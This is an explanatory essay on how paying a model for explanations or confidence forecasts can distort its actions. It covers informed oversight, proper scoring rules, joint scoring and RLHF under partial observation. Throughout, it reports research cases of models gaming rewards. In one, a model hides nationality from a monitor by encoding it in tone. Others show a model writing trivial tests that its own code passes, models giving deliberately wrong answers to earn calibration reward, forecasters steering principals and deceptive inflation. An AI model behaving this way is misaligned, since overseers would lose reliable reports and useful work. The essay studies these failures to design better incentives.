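# How paying a model for explanations distorts the actions it chooses

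## Why one model that acts and explains has mixed incentives

Developers often want one AI model to both choose a good action and explain it in a way that a person can check. For example, a coding model might repair a program and describe the repair, or a planning model might propose a route and give reasons for it. When training rewards the explanation as well as the action, the model has an incentive to choose actions whose explanations score well. It may then choose an action that is worse for the task because the explanation earns more reward. Here, action distortion means a change in the chosen action that is caused by rewarding explanations and lowers the value of the work.

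The training method here is reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-reward actions become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states, or situations, to actions. In a language model, the state is the text so far and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, so *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. We can also treat the whole answer or plan as one action, and the report is the text that explains or discloses it. The actor is the part of the system that chooses the answer and the reporter is the part that writes the report, though one network can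 be both.

### The informed oversight problem

An overseer, the person or model that sets the reward, can reward good actions only as far as it can recognise them. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a LessWrong post, briefly formalises this problem. An agent produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from the overseer, who actually cares about U(y). If B(y) estimates U(y) as well as the agent itself could, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising U. But while producing y, the agent may have worked out something that the overseer never thought of, even if the overseer is smarter.

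Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer may be able to solve the puzzle too, perhaps with a different solution, and still be unable to tell whether the agent's fragment belongs to any full solution. Or suppose the overseer wants cat pictures with no hidden messages. It cannot tell which pictures contain them, so it has to reward both kinds equally.

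The Sudoku agent can explain its choice by showing the rest of the grid, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean, only that it is not. An unsigned comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* recasts this as the harder question of how to get the agent that proposed an action to give the arguments against it.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who set out the problem, illustrated it with a system trained to make original art under an overseer who cannot tell original work from plagiarism. In a later example with higher stakes, a system defends a computer network, and the overseer can see every bit that crosses the interface but does not understand what the traffic does.

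One remedy is to give low approval to any action the overseer cannot understand. This is cautious but could sacrifice a lot. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics the overseer cannot understand. An overseer who always refuses such proposals ends up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

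Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a modern form of the remedy in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. Their method trains a model only on the immediate reward for each step plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will prove later, so the model has no incentive to learn long plans whose purpose the overseer cannot see. They acknowledge that this training would make it difficult or impossible for a system to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant.

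If the overseer rewards any action that turns out well, even one it doesn't understand, the model can again be rewarded for brilliant moves. But the original problem also returns, because the overseer has to judge the outcome too. For example, a network defender that is rewarded whenever no attack is visible can earn the reward by disabling the detector.

The other remedy is to have the agent explain its action, and there is some reason to think such explanations are informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped a predictor anticipate that model's behaviour more than another model's explanation of the same answer did, across all five model families tested. Christiano considered also rewarding the agent for its explanation. As Saunders recounts in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, a single agent would choose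 an action and an explanation together. Its reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is.

### One reward for two jobs

Write U(a) for the task value of action a, E(a, m) for the score of report m about that action, and w for the weight of the explanation payment. The total reward is

R = U(a) + w·E(a, m).

The model's report affects only its explanation score, but its action affects both that score and the action's own value, U(a). For each action, the model can look for the report with the highest score, E*(a), so it chooses the action that maximises U(a) + w·E*(a), where w is the weight on explanation. Rewarding explanations would add a constant to every option and leave their ranking unchanged if E* were the same for every action, but it rarely is. Some actions are simple to describe and others leave a great deal to describe,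 so rewarding the report also rewards choosing actions whose reports can score well.

Suppose a model chooses the action with the highest total of task value plus w times explanation score. Compared with the best action for the task, another action might have a task value lower by dU and an explanation score higher by dE. The model prefers this second action when w·dE is greater than dU, or equivalently when w is greater than dU/dE. Whichever action it chooses, the task value lost is therefore at most w times the explanation score gained. If explanation scores have a bounded range, a small w guarantees a small loss.

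Suppose a model can repair a program in three ways. Action A is an intricate repair that works best but is hard to explain. Action B is a simpler repair that covers fewer cases. Action C is A plus an extra test, which takes time and gives the model more to report.

| Action | Task value U | Explanation score E | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intricate repair | 10 | 2 | 10.4 | 11 | 14 |
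| C: A plus an extra test | 9 | 5 | 10 | 11.5 | 19 |
| B: simpler repair | 8 | 6 | 9.2 | 11 | 20 |

C has 1 unit less task value than A but 3 units more explanation score, so it overtakes A at w = 1/3. B has 1 unit less task value than C and 1 unit more explanation score, so it overtakes C at w = 1. The model therefore chooses A when w is below 1/3, C when w is between 1/3 and 1, and B when w is above 1. Without C, it would switch from A to B at w = 1/2. The option to add something reportable makes the model leave A at a lower w and delays its move to B, the simple repair, until a higher w.

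Both departures appear in the early discussion of the problem. According to the comment on Arbital, if the agent is rewarded for information and also picks the action, "you get actions optimized to be info-rich", which is the move from A to C. Saunders described the incentive to choose actions that the agent can explain well but that are not necessarily good, which is the move to B.

He also saw a complication that the formula hides. An overseer cannot pay U(a) directly; it pays its own estimate, and a frank explanation may lower that estimate. An agent in this position can forgo the explanation payment, take an action that merely looks good and keep quiet about the rest. (A related cost, overjustification, arises when a model gives up true reward to supply its overseer with more favourable information.)

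Saunders proposed that the overseer remember every past explanation, judge each action in light of them before reading the new one, and reward only information it did not already have. An agent that finds a bad action that looks good then does best to take it and explain what is wrong with it. The agent is rewarded once for both the action and the explanation, and the trick earns nothing afterwards. This removes much of the conflict between explaining an action and looking good, but the agent still performs the bad action the first time, partly because disclosing it is well rewarded. The incentive to choose actions that reveal a lot of new information therefore remains, as a drawback of teaching the overseer. Saunders also noted that rewarding each kind of explanation only once makes explaining harder to learn, and that an agent may be able to carry out a deception for some time before it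 can explain it.

Credit assignment, the part of training that determines which parts of an output a reward strengthens, can distort the model's answers even if the model doesn't plan ahead for its report. If the model receives one total reward at the end of a text that contains both the answer and the report, training strengthens the tokens of both. An answer that happened to precede a high-scoring report therefore becomes more likely next time.

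An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows a reward for one part of a task affecting another in this way, although there the reward for a decision changed the text written before it, rather than the reverse. A language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewrite alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which carries the reward for the decision back to the rewriting step, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions scored higher than they could have without information about nationality. When the researchers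 trained each step only on its own reward, the model did not develop the hidden signal and reached roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality.

### Worse actions, untrue accounts and useful tests

A model that picks B because B is easy to explain may describe B with complete accuracy, but the developer still gets an inferior repair. A model can also pick A, the best action, and make up a reason for it. That explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't give the considerations that produced the action, but the task is done just as well.

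Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, removed a cue, such as a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the model's answer changed in the way its explanation implied. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used a similar test on newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. A short misleading insertion changed their answers to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. In a separate query, both models said that the insertion would not change their answer. Because the query was separate, it cannot have affected the arithmetic. These tests are better at showing that an explanation is wrong than at confirming that it is right because, as Zeng and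 colleagues point out, a report can predict behaviour correctly without revealing the mechanism behind it.

Checking reports more strictly addresses the made-up reason, but it doesn't help the developer who received B with an honest description. If passing the stricter check also earns a larger reward, the model has more reason to choose B.

Counting the tests a model runs or the questions it asks cannot establish distortion, because the information gathered may improve the result enough to justify the effort. The extra test in C counts as distortion only because it takes more effort than its benefit to the repair justifies. The 9 in the table already includes that benefit. If the test had caught a fault worth 2 units, C would have a task value of 11 and would win without any reward for explanation. Some developers will knowingly accept distortion in the form of a legibility tax, the accuracy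 a model loses when training makes it easy to follow as well as correct.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a reward for explanations distorts a model's actions requires comparing two training runs on the same task, one with the reward and one without. The best control still has the model write the report but sets w to zero, since writing reasons may itself change the quality of an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains a similar comparison, though the reward was for readability rather than explanation. The DeepSeek team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. With the reward, the reasoning stayed consistent and was easier to read, mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower.

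A change in behaviour after explanation training is weaker evidence of mixed incentives than it may seem. Guo and colleagues trained models to reproduce fixed explanations, with no reward that could favour one action over another, and the models' answers to ordinary questions still drifted. A penalty for departing from the original answers reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it. Some of the change therefore comes from training the same network to act and explain, whatever the incentives.

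*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that its stated rules and behaviour agree, which the model can achieve by changing either one. The accuracy of a predictor that never saw the stated rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5% when training changed the behaviour, but only to 73.2% when it changed the explanations. The change in behaviour made the model more generic, which is what a pull towards easily explained actions would produce. More generic answers may still be just as good, since predictability doesn't measure how well the model does the task.

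So the comparison also needs a measure of task value that doesn't depend on the report. A rating from an overseer who has read the explanation is unsuitable, because a persuasive report can raise the rating of a poor action. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent argue for its action before approval can make it more likely to win reward for a single bad step. In their programming experiment, a model could influence its own score because it wrote the tests that its code then had to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The model trained by their step-by-step method earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

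## Proofs about paying for forecasts of one's own actions

The simplest report a model can give about its own action is a forecast of the probability that the action will succeed. The developer can then observe whether it succeeded and pay for accuracy. Because the action and the report both have numerical values, we can calculate when the explanation payment changes the action and by how much. Much of the theory comes from economists and computer scientists who studied experts advising a decision maker. It now applies directly to language models that state their confidence in an answer.

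### Why predictable outcomes pay better

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the probability q it reported for an event and whether the event happened. Let c be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is −(q − c)². The logarithmic score is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) otherwise. Both reach their maximum of zero when the forecaster gives full probability to what actually happens. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

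Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. Its expected Brier score is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The forecaster can remove the first term by reporting q = p, which is why the rule is proper. The second term is a penalty for unpredictability that stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and 0 for a certain event. The logarithmic score also penalizes unpredictability. With natural logarithms, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.693 on a coin toss and −0.325 on the 90% event.

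Unlike a weather forecaster, who does not choose the weather, a model that chooses its own action also chooses how predictable the outcome will be. The second term therefore gives it a reason to prefer some actions over others.

A strictly proper scoring rule cannot avoid the problem by giving honest forecasters the same expected score whatever the true probability. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give the general reason. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the true probability is a straight line. Honest reporting earns the highest expected score at each probability, so an honest forecaster's score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Under a strictly proper rule, this curve bends everywhere, so it cannot be flat. If the rule also treats success and failure alike,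 the curve is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends.

Adding the forecaster's reported uncertainty, q(1 − q), to the Brier score does not repair the rule, because the forecaster then does best by exaggerating its uncertainty. If it believes the probability is p, its optimal report is p/2 + 1/4, so a forecaster who believes 90% reports 70%.

### Talking down the better action

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision maker, called the principal, who asks an expert for a forecast about each available action and then takes the action that looks best. The principal can score only the forecast for the chosen action, because nobody sees what the other actions would have led to.

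Their example, which Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, reproduces, has two actions. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The principal wants success and pays the expert by the logarithmic score. If the expert reports both probabilities honestly, the principal takes A and the expert expects

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = −0.693.

If the expert instead puts A's chance at 0.2 and reports B honestly, the principal takes B. The expert now expects

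0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562.

The expert gains 0.131 and the principal's chance of success halves. The false forecast about A doesn't reduce the expert's score because the principal never tries A, so no outcome tests the forecast. Overstating B would be a worse strategy. To make B look better than A, the expert would have to report more than 0.5 for it, and the rule would then score that false number. A report of 0.51 earns about −0.703, slightly less than honest reporting.

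Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert an incentive for honesty if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal can use it without assigning a value to each one. For rules that score only the chosen action's forecast, the result follows from the convex curve. Any strictly proper symmetric rule pays an honest forecaster more for an action with a 0.25 chance of success than for one with a 0.5 chance, but a principal who wants success prefers the second.

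In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, which withholds the care, because any higher forecast triggers the care and so turns out far too high. Asking for separate forecasts with and without care doesn't help. Honest answers lead to treatment and an expected Brier score of −0.16. If the forecaster falsely says that treatment would raise the chance of death above 90%, the unit withholds it and the forecaster expects a better score, −0.09, because death without the care is easier to predict than recovery with it.

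Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are called performative predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the expert's beliefs after it is made. The hospital's 70% is not a fixed point, because announcing it makes the true chance 90%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that suitable conditioning can make the quantity being forecast independent of the forecast, but that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to elicit correct forecasts.

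One proposed solution is to base the score on an unbiased estimate of the forecast's divergence. In the Brier case, this means paying for (q − p)² alone and leaving out p(1 − p). A single outcome isn't enough to separate the two terms, so the method uses the outcomes c₁ and c₂ of two independent trials of the same action. The product (q − c₁)(q − c₂) equals (q − p)² on average. This requires somebody to carry out the action twice under the same conditions.

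Paying for forecasts can distort the actions of a model that both acts and forecasts, even if its reports are honest, because the model can take B and truthfully report a 25% chance of success. If success is worth 1 and the forecast has weight w, A is worth 0.5 − 0.693w and B is worth 0.25 − 0.562w, so the model prefers B once w exceeds about 1.9.

### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

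Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers by paying 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and added the Brier score to the reward:

R = c − (q − c)².

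Here c is 1 if the answer is correct. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

That last possibility is worrying. A language model can always write nonsense, state that it has no confidence in it, and collect a perfect calibration score. Damani and colleagues proved that this never beats a real attempt under their reward. For any given answer, the confidence affects only the Brier term, so the model does best to report its true chance p of being right. Its expected reward is then

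p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct, together with an honest confidence.

The proof depends on the weight of the Brier term. With weight w, the expected reward for an honest report is

p − w·p(1 − p).

The reward's slope is 1 − w(1 − 2p), which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − w. The reward therefore rises with p everywhere only if w is at most 1. If w is greater than 1, some answers with a higher chance of being right earn less than answers with a lower chance.

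At w = 3, an answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, so the model does better by choosing it. More generally, when w is above 1, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than any answer whose chance of being right is below 1 − 1/w. That threshold is 1/2 at w = 2, 2/3 at w = 3 and 9/10 at w = 10.

Some developers may want such a threshold. If wrong answers do harm, they may prefer a model that declines to answer when its chance of being right is below 50%, and a nonsense answer with zero confidence is a clumsy way to decline. The threshold counts as distortion here because the task reward gives wrong answers and refusals the same value, zero, so a model that declines gives up a chance of being right and gains no task reward in return. A developer who wants refusals can add a penalty for errors to the task reward, where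 its size is visible.

Damani and colleagues also state the condition for other scoring rules. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as the extra calibration loss a model incurs when it is right rather than wrong. Under the Brier score, a model with honest confidence p has a loss of (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong, so the loss is larger for being right when p is below 1/2. The difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1.

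For the logarithmic score the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough to rule out deliberate error. At w = 1, an answer that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of about −0.07, again less than the zero for a surely wrong answer. The break-even point is about 65%. The problem shrinks quickly with a smaller weight. At w = 0.1, deliberate error has the higher expected reward only when the best answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. A developer could reasonably ignore that case, even though the theorem fails.

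Even at w = 1 with the Brier score, the theorem guarantees only that better answers receive a higher expected reward, and the difference can be small. The expected reward is p², so raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the plain correctness reward, both improvements add 0.10. Halving the weight changes the two gains to 0.065 and 0.135. The combined reward at w = 1 therefore gives the model relatively little incentive to improve on hard questions.

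### What happened in training

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from each training question, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 of these questions. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems and with two other starting models.

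| Task and starting model | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

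Calibration improves greatly, and accuracy falls very little. The main HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so the 0.9-point drop is nine questions, which is within ordinary sampling error. But the difference has the same sign in all four rows, so there may be a small real loss. On six other datasets, the HotpotQA model trained with the Brier term was more accurate than the one trained without it (56.2% against 53.9%) and had lower calibration error (0.21 against 0.46).

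The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of incentives, because the models trained only for correctness also didn't state a confidence during training. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty at test time, its accuracy was 62.3% and its calibration error was still 0.34, so most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty.

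They also tried removing the reward for correctness, which is like making w infinite. Starting from the model that already scored 63.0%, training on the Brier score alone drove accuracy to zero. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, as the formula predicts. When the researchers changed only the credit assignment, applying the same reward to the tokens of the uncertainty analysis and the confidence but not to the reasoning and the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Calibration error was somewhat higher than with the combined reward, at 0.08 against 0.03. Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning accuracy and calibration together helps both.

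The logarithmic score was tested in a guessing game. The model saw between zero and five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With so little information, the best guess is rarely more than 65% likely to be right, so the logarithmic reward favours the invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that answer almost every time and had 0% accuracy with perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

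The logarithmic score did much less damage on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and the model showed no sign of giving up on questions. Damani and colleagues think that this kind of failure depends on the data and the size of the model. An incentive to fail on purpose has an effect only if training finds the strategy, and in the guessing game the strategy was in the prompt. The HotpotQA result is therefore weak reassurance about larger models, which may be better at finding the strategy without being given it.

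For the mathematics task, the researchers trained one version of the model to first imitate a stronger model's uncertainty analyses. Its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone. It had often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. A lower score after this kind of training can therefore come from a formatting habit rather than a tendency to choose worse answers.

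### Remedies and their price

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply to the reward that Damani and colleagues use, because that reward isn't symmetric. It gives extra for success, and in the two-action example the expected reward is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer had proposed a general version in 2020, in which the expert chooses the action and is paid in proportion to the value that the principal gets from the result. The expert then has no reason to choose anything but the best action.

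This works well when there is an answer key. Without one, the principal has to write down how much every outcome is worth, which is often the hardest part of the problem. Hudson points out that the method can also fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or its ability to report that value, and the principal may want the probabilities for their own sake.

Another approach is to give every action some chance of being taken, so that outcomes can test any forecast. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder showed in 2011 that a principal can elicit accurate forecasts for all actions by choosing at random in this way and dividing each score by the probability of the action it took. Rare actions then count for more when they occur, so the expert's expected payment no longer depends on which actions are likely. In the two-action example, understating A as 0.2 now lowers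 the expert's expected payment by about 0.22.

However, the principal must actually be willing to take the bad actions. A hospital, for example, can't withhold treatment from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest. The payments also become erratic. If the principal takes B 1% of the time and B succeeds, the expert's score becomes −139 instead of −1.39. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

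*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who has a personal stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks a forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster gets a kickback from the hall's owner. Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, a payment that cancels the expert's stake and leaves an ordinary proper score.

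Suppose the kickback is worth 0.1 and the mayor moves indoors when the chance of rain is above 50%. A forecaster who believes 45% loses only 0.0025 in Brier score by reporting just over 50%, and gains 0.1. If the mayor deducts 0.1 from the forecaster's pay whenever she moves indoors, the gain disappears. But she has to know the size of the kickback, and if she is wrong by 0.02, the forecaster can still profit from a false report whenever its true belief is within about 14 percentage points of the threshold. Multiplying the score by four halves that distance. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind on the incentive to misreport, the size of the misreport and the loss to the principal (here, the mayor). He also shows that the score needs to penalize errors steeply only near the points where the decision changes.

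Boutilier's mayor sees whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony, so she can check every forecast. Compensation is harder for a model that forecasts the results of its own actions, because the developer would have to add back w·p(1 − p) for each action. That requires knowing p, which the payment is supposed to elicit.

### Competition between forecasters

In Hudson's remedy, the principal asks two or more forecasters about every action and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others. An action that is easy to predict raises every forecaster's score equally, so the advantage cancels out. The effect of an action that makes the world harder to predict also cancels out, as explained in an exchange under the LessWrong post *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*. The remedy doesn't require a value for each outcome or random choice.

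When forecasters disagree, the principal in Hudson's main version believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. In the example with actions A and B, there are now two forecasters who both know the true probabilities. If both are honest, the principal takes A and each expects zero. If one understates A as 0.2, the principal still believes the other's 0.5 and takes A, and the forecaster that lied loses about 0.22 to its rival. If both understate A, the principal takes B and each expects zero, but either could gain 0.22 by reporting honestly instead. Overstating B also fails, because a forecaster that claims 0.6 gets B chosen and then loses about 0.25 to a rival that reported 0.25.

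Hudson proves that under a zero-sum scoring rule, the principal takes its best action and the forecasters are honest about it in every equilibrium, meaning every case where no forecaster can gain by changing its own report. The forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but their incentive to be honest about them is weak. A limited amount of random choice strengthens that incentive, and the principal can restrict the random choice to actions it would be willing to take anyway. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve the result, so developers are unlikely to arrive at the right incentive by accident.

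The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and this matters more when a forecaster also acts. Suppose the acting model correctly assigns an action a 90% chance of success, while its rival assigns 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the acting model's expected payment for that action is about 0.37, compared with zero for actions that both models forecast equally well. The zero-sum payment would therefore favour actions whose outcomes the rival can't predict as well. Using two copies of the same model reduces the difference in information, provided that both copies see the same material.

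Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences favoured actions with higher predicted value. Hudson deliberately let each forecaster learn from its influence on the principal's choice during training, the most direct way to create the problem.

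Without a remedy, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate because the model steered the principal towards actions that were easy to forecast. Average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving at the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant and changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, more forecasters or a different decision rule.

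In another run, Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate the principal and tried to train it to stop. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different versions of the model reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the incentive to manipulate. Hudson suspects that small disagreements between the versions help because they give the more accurate one a reason to get a neglected action chosen. This is encouraging, but ordinary training doesn't usually pass a learning signal through the principal's decision. The simulation shows that the remedy works when the incentive is strong, but not how often the incentive arises in practice.

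### From probabilities to words

Most explanations in words have no equivalent of a proper scoring rule. A developer can check a forecast of rain against the weather, but no later event reveals which considerations led a model to choose an action. Some texts can be scored against a reference text, but there usually isn't one for a model's reasons, so the payment depends on a judge's opinion of the explanation.

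The guarantee that w = 1 is safe doesn't extend to paying for explanations. It holds for forecasts because the expected Brier score of an honest report depends only on p, so two answers with nearly the same chance of being right have nearly the same score. Their explanations can have very different scores. Suppose one answer is right 61% of the time and another 60%, and a judge scores the second answer's explanation 0.2 higher. The model chooses the worse answer as soon as w exceeds 0.05. If the two probabilities are closer, an even smaller w is enough. A small w still limits how much task value the model gives up, but no positive w guarantees that it picks the best answer.

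It may be possible to pay for information according to its effect on a decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends joint scoring to the question of which outcomes an adviser should mention. In its example, a principal chooses between old software and an update. The four possible outcomes are exceeding the target (worth 10), meeting it (9), a minor failure (5) and a major failure (0). When all four outcomes are listed separately, the old software is slightly better, at 7.6 against 7.45. Merging the two good outcomes doesn't change the choice. Merging the two kinds of failure as well makes the update look better, at 7.75 against 7.4, because it hides that most of the update's failures are major.

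One proof shows that no payment to a single adviser can reliably elicit the simplest sufficient description. The vaguest description must earn the most, or the adviser would never give it when it is enough. But then the adviser can always give it, and the principal can't tell that something is missing. The problem can be solved with two advisers, where one gives a description and the other may add detail. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second adviser wins a large payment from the first. The first adviser therefore includes everything that could change the principal's decision and leaves out the rest.

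The researchers trained a model to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a judge. It learned to reveal 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge's accuracy stayed above 98.5%. They then had language models propose tests to help a judge decide which of two programs was better. Claude Opus 5 gave almost 14 tests when simply asked for tests. Strongly worded requests for brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts that described the two-adviser game and asked the model to play it well led to fewer tests and better decisions than the ordinary prompts. When the researchers trained eight open models with the reward itself, six learned to give fewer tests, and the accuracy of the judge's decisions fell significantly for only one.

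In these experiments the digits and programs already existed, so the advisers could not choose worse ones to improve their reports. Whether the method would protect a model's actions depends on the exact payment rule. In the basic two-adviser game, the first adviser's payment in equilibrium equals the simplicity of its description, so if that adviser also wrote the program, it would gain by writing one that needs few tests to judge. The version used for training pays each adviser for the change in simplicity since the previous description. That change is zero once the descriptions settle, so the incentive to choose easily described actions largely cancels, as it does in Hudson's forecasting contest.

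All of this requires a judge whose verdict the reporter can't simply talk into a higher payment. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, analyses advice in words and separates two effects of a report. It should influence what the principal does, but "it must not write its own answer key". An honest report remains the adviser's best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more the adviser earns by being honest when the evaluation is independent of its report, and D is what it could gain from swaying the decision. L measures how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation, and ε measures how far the adviser's report can shift that evaluation. If the payment can vary by 1 and a report can shift the probability of a favourable verdict by 0.1, γ must exceed 0.2 even if the adviser has no interest in the decision. Paying ten times as much makes D relatively less important, but it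 multiplies both γ and L by ten, so it doesn't help when the explanation can sway the judge.

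## Proofs about an overseer who sees only part of the work

An AI agent can have a reason to display its work even if nobody rewards it for explanations. If the overseer who approves the work sees only part of it, the agent gains when more of its good work becomes visible and when its failures stay hidden. This overseer could judge the work correctly but doesn't see everything that happened, whereas in the informed oversight problem the overseer may be unable to judge an action.

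### What the overseer sees and believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each output, and the model then trains on those values. In the paper's main examples, an agent installs software while the overseer reads only the log.

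A run of the agent is a sequence of states s, such as "Python installed" followed by "NumPy installed". Its true return G(s) is the total value of the run to the overseer. The overseer sees only an observation O(s), here the log, and different runs can leave the same log. From the log the overseer forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that might have produced it. The apparent return is the average true return under that belief:

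G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′.

Lang and colleagues assume that the overseer usually prefers the log with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. They also assume that a given run always leaves the same log. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns the apparent return, G_obs, instead of the true return, G, because it treats the overseer's choices as judgements of what really happened.

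Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. The overestimation error E⁺ of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's runs, these errors account for the whole difference between appearance and truth:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

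### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent can therefore look better without doing better work, either by making the overseer overestimate it more or by making the overseer underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a harmful form of each by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation (E⁺) and a higher apparent return (J_obs) than the best policy. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation (E⁻) and a lower true return (J) than the best policy.

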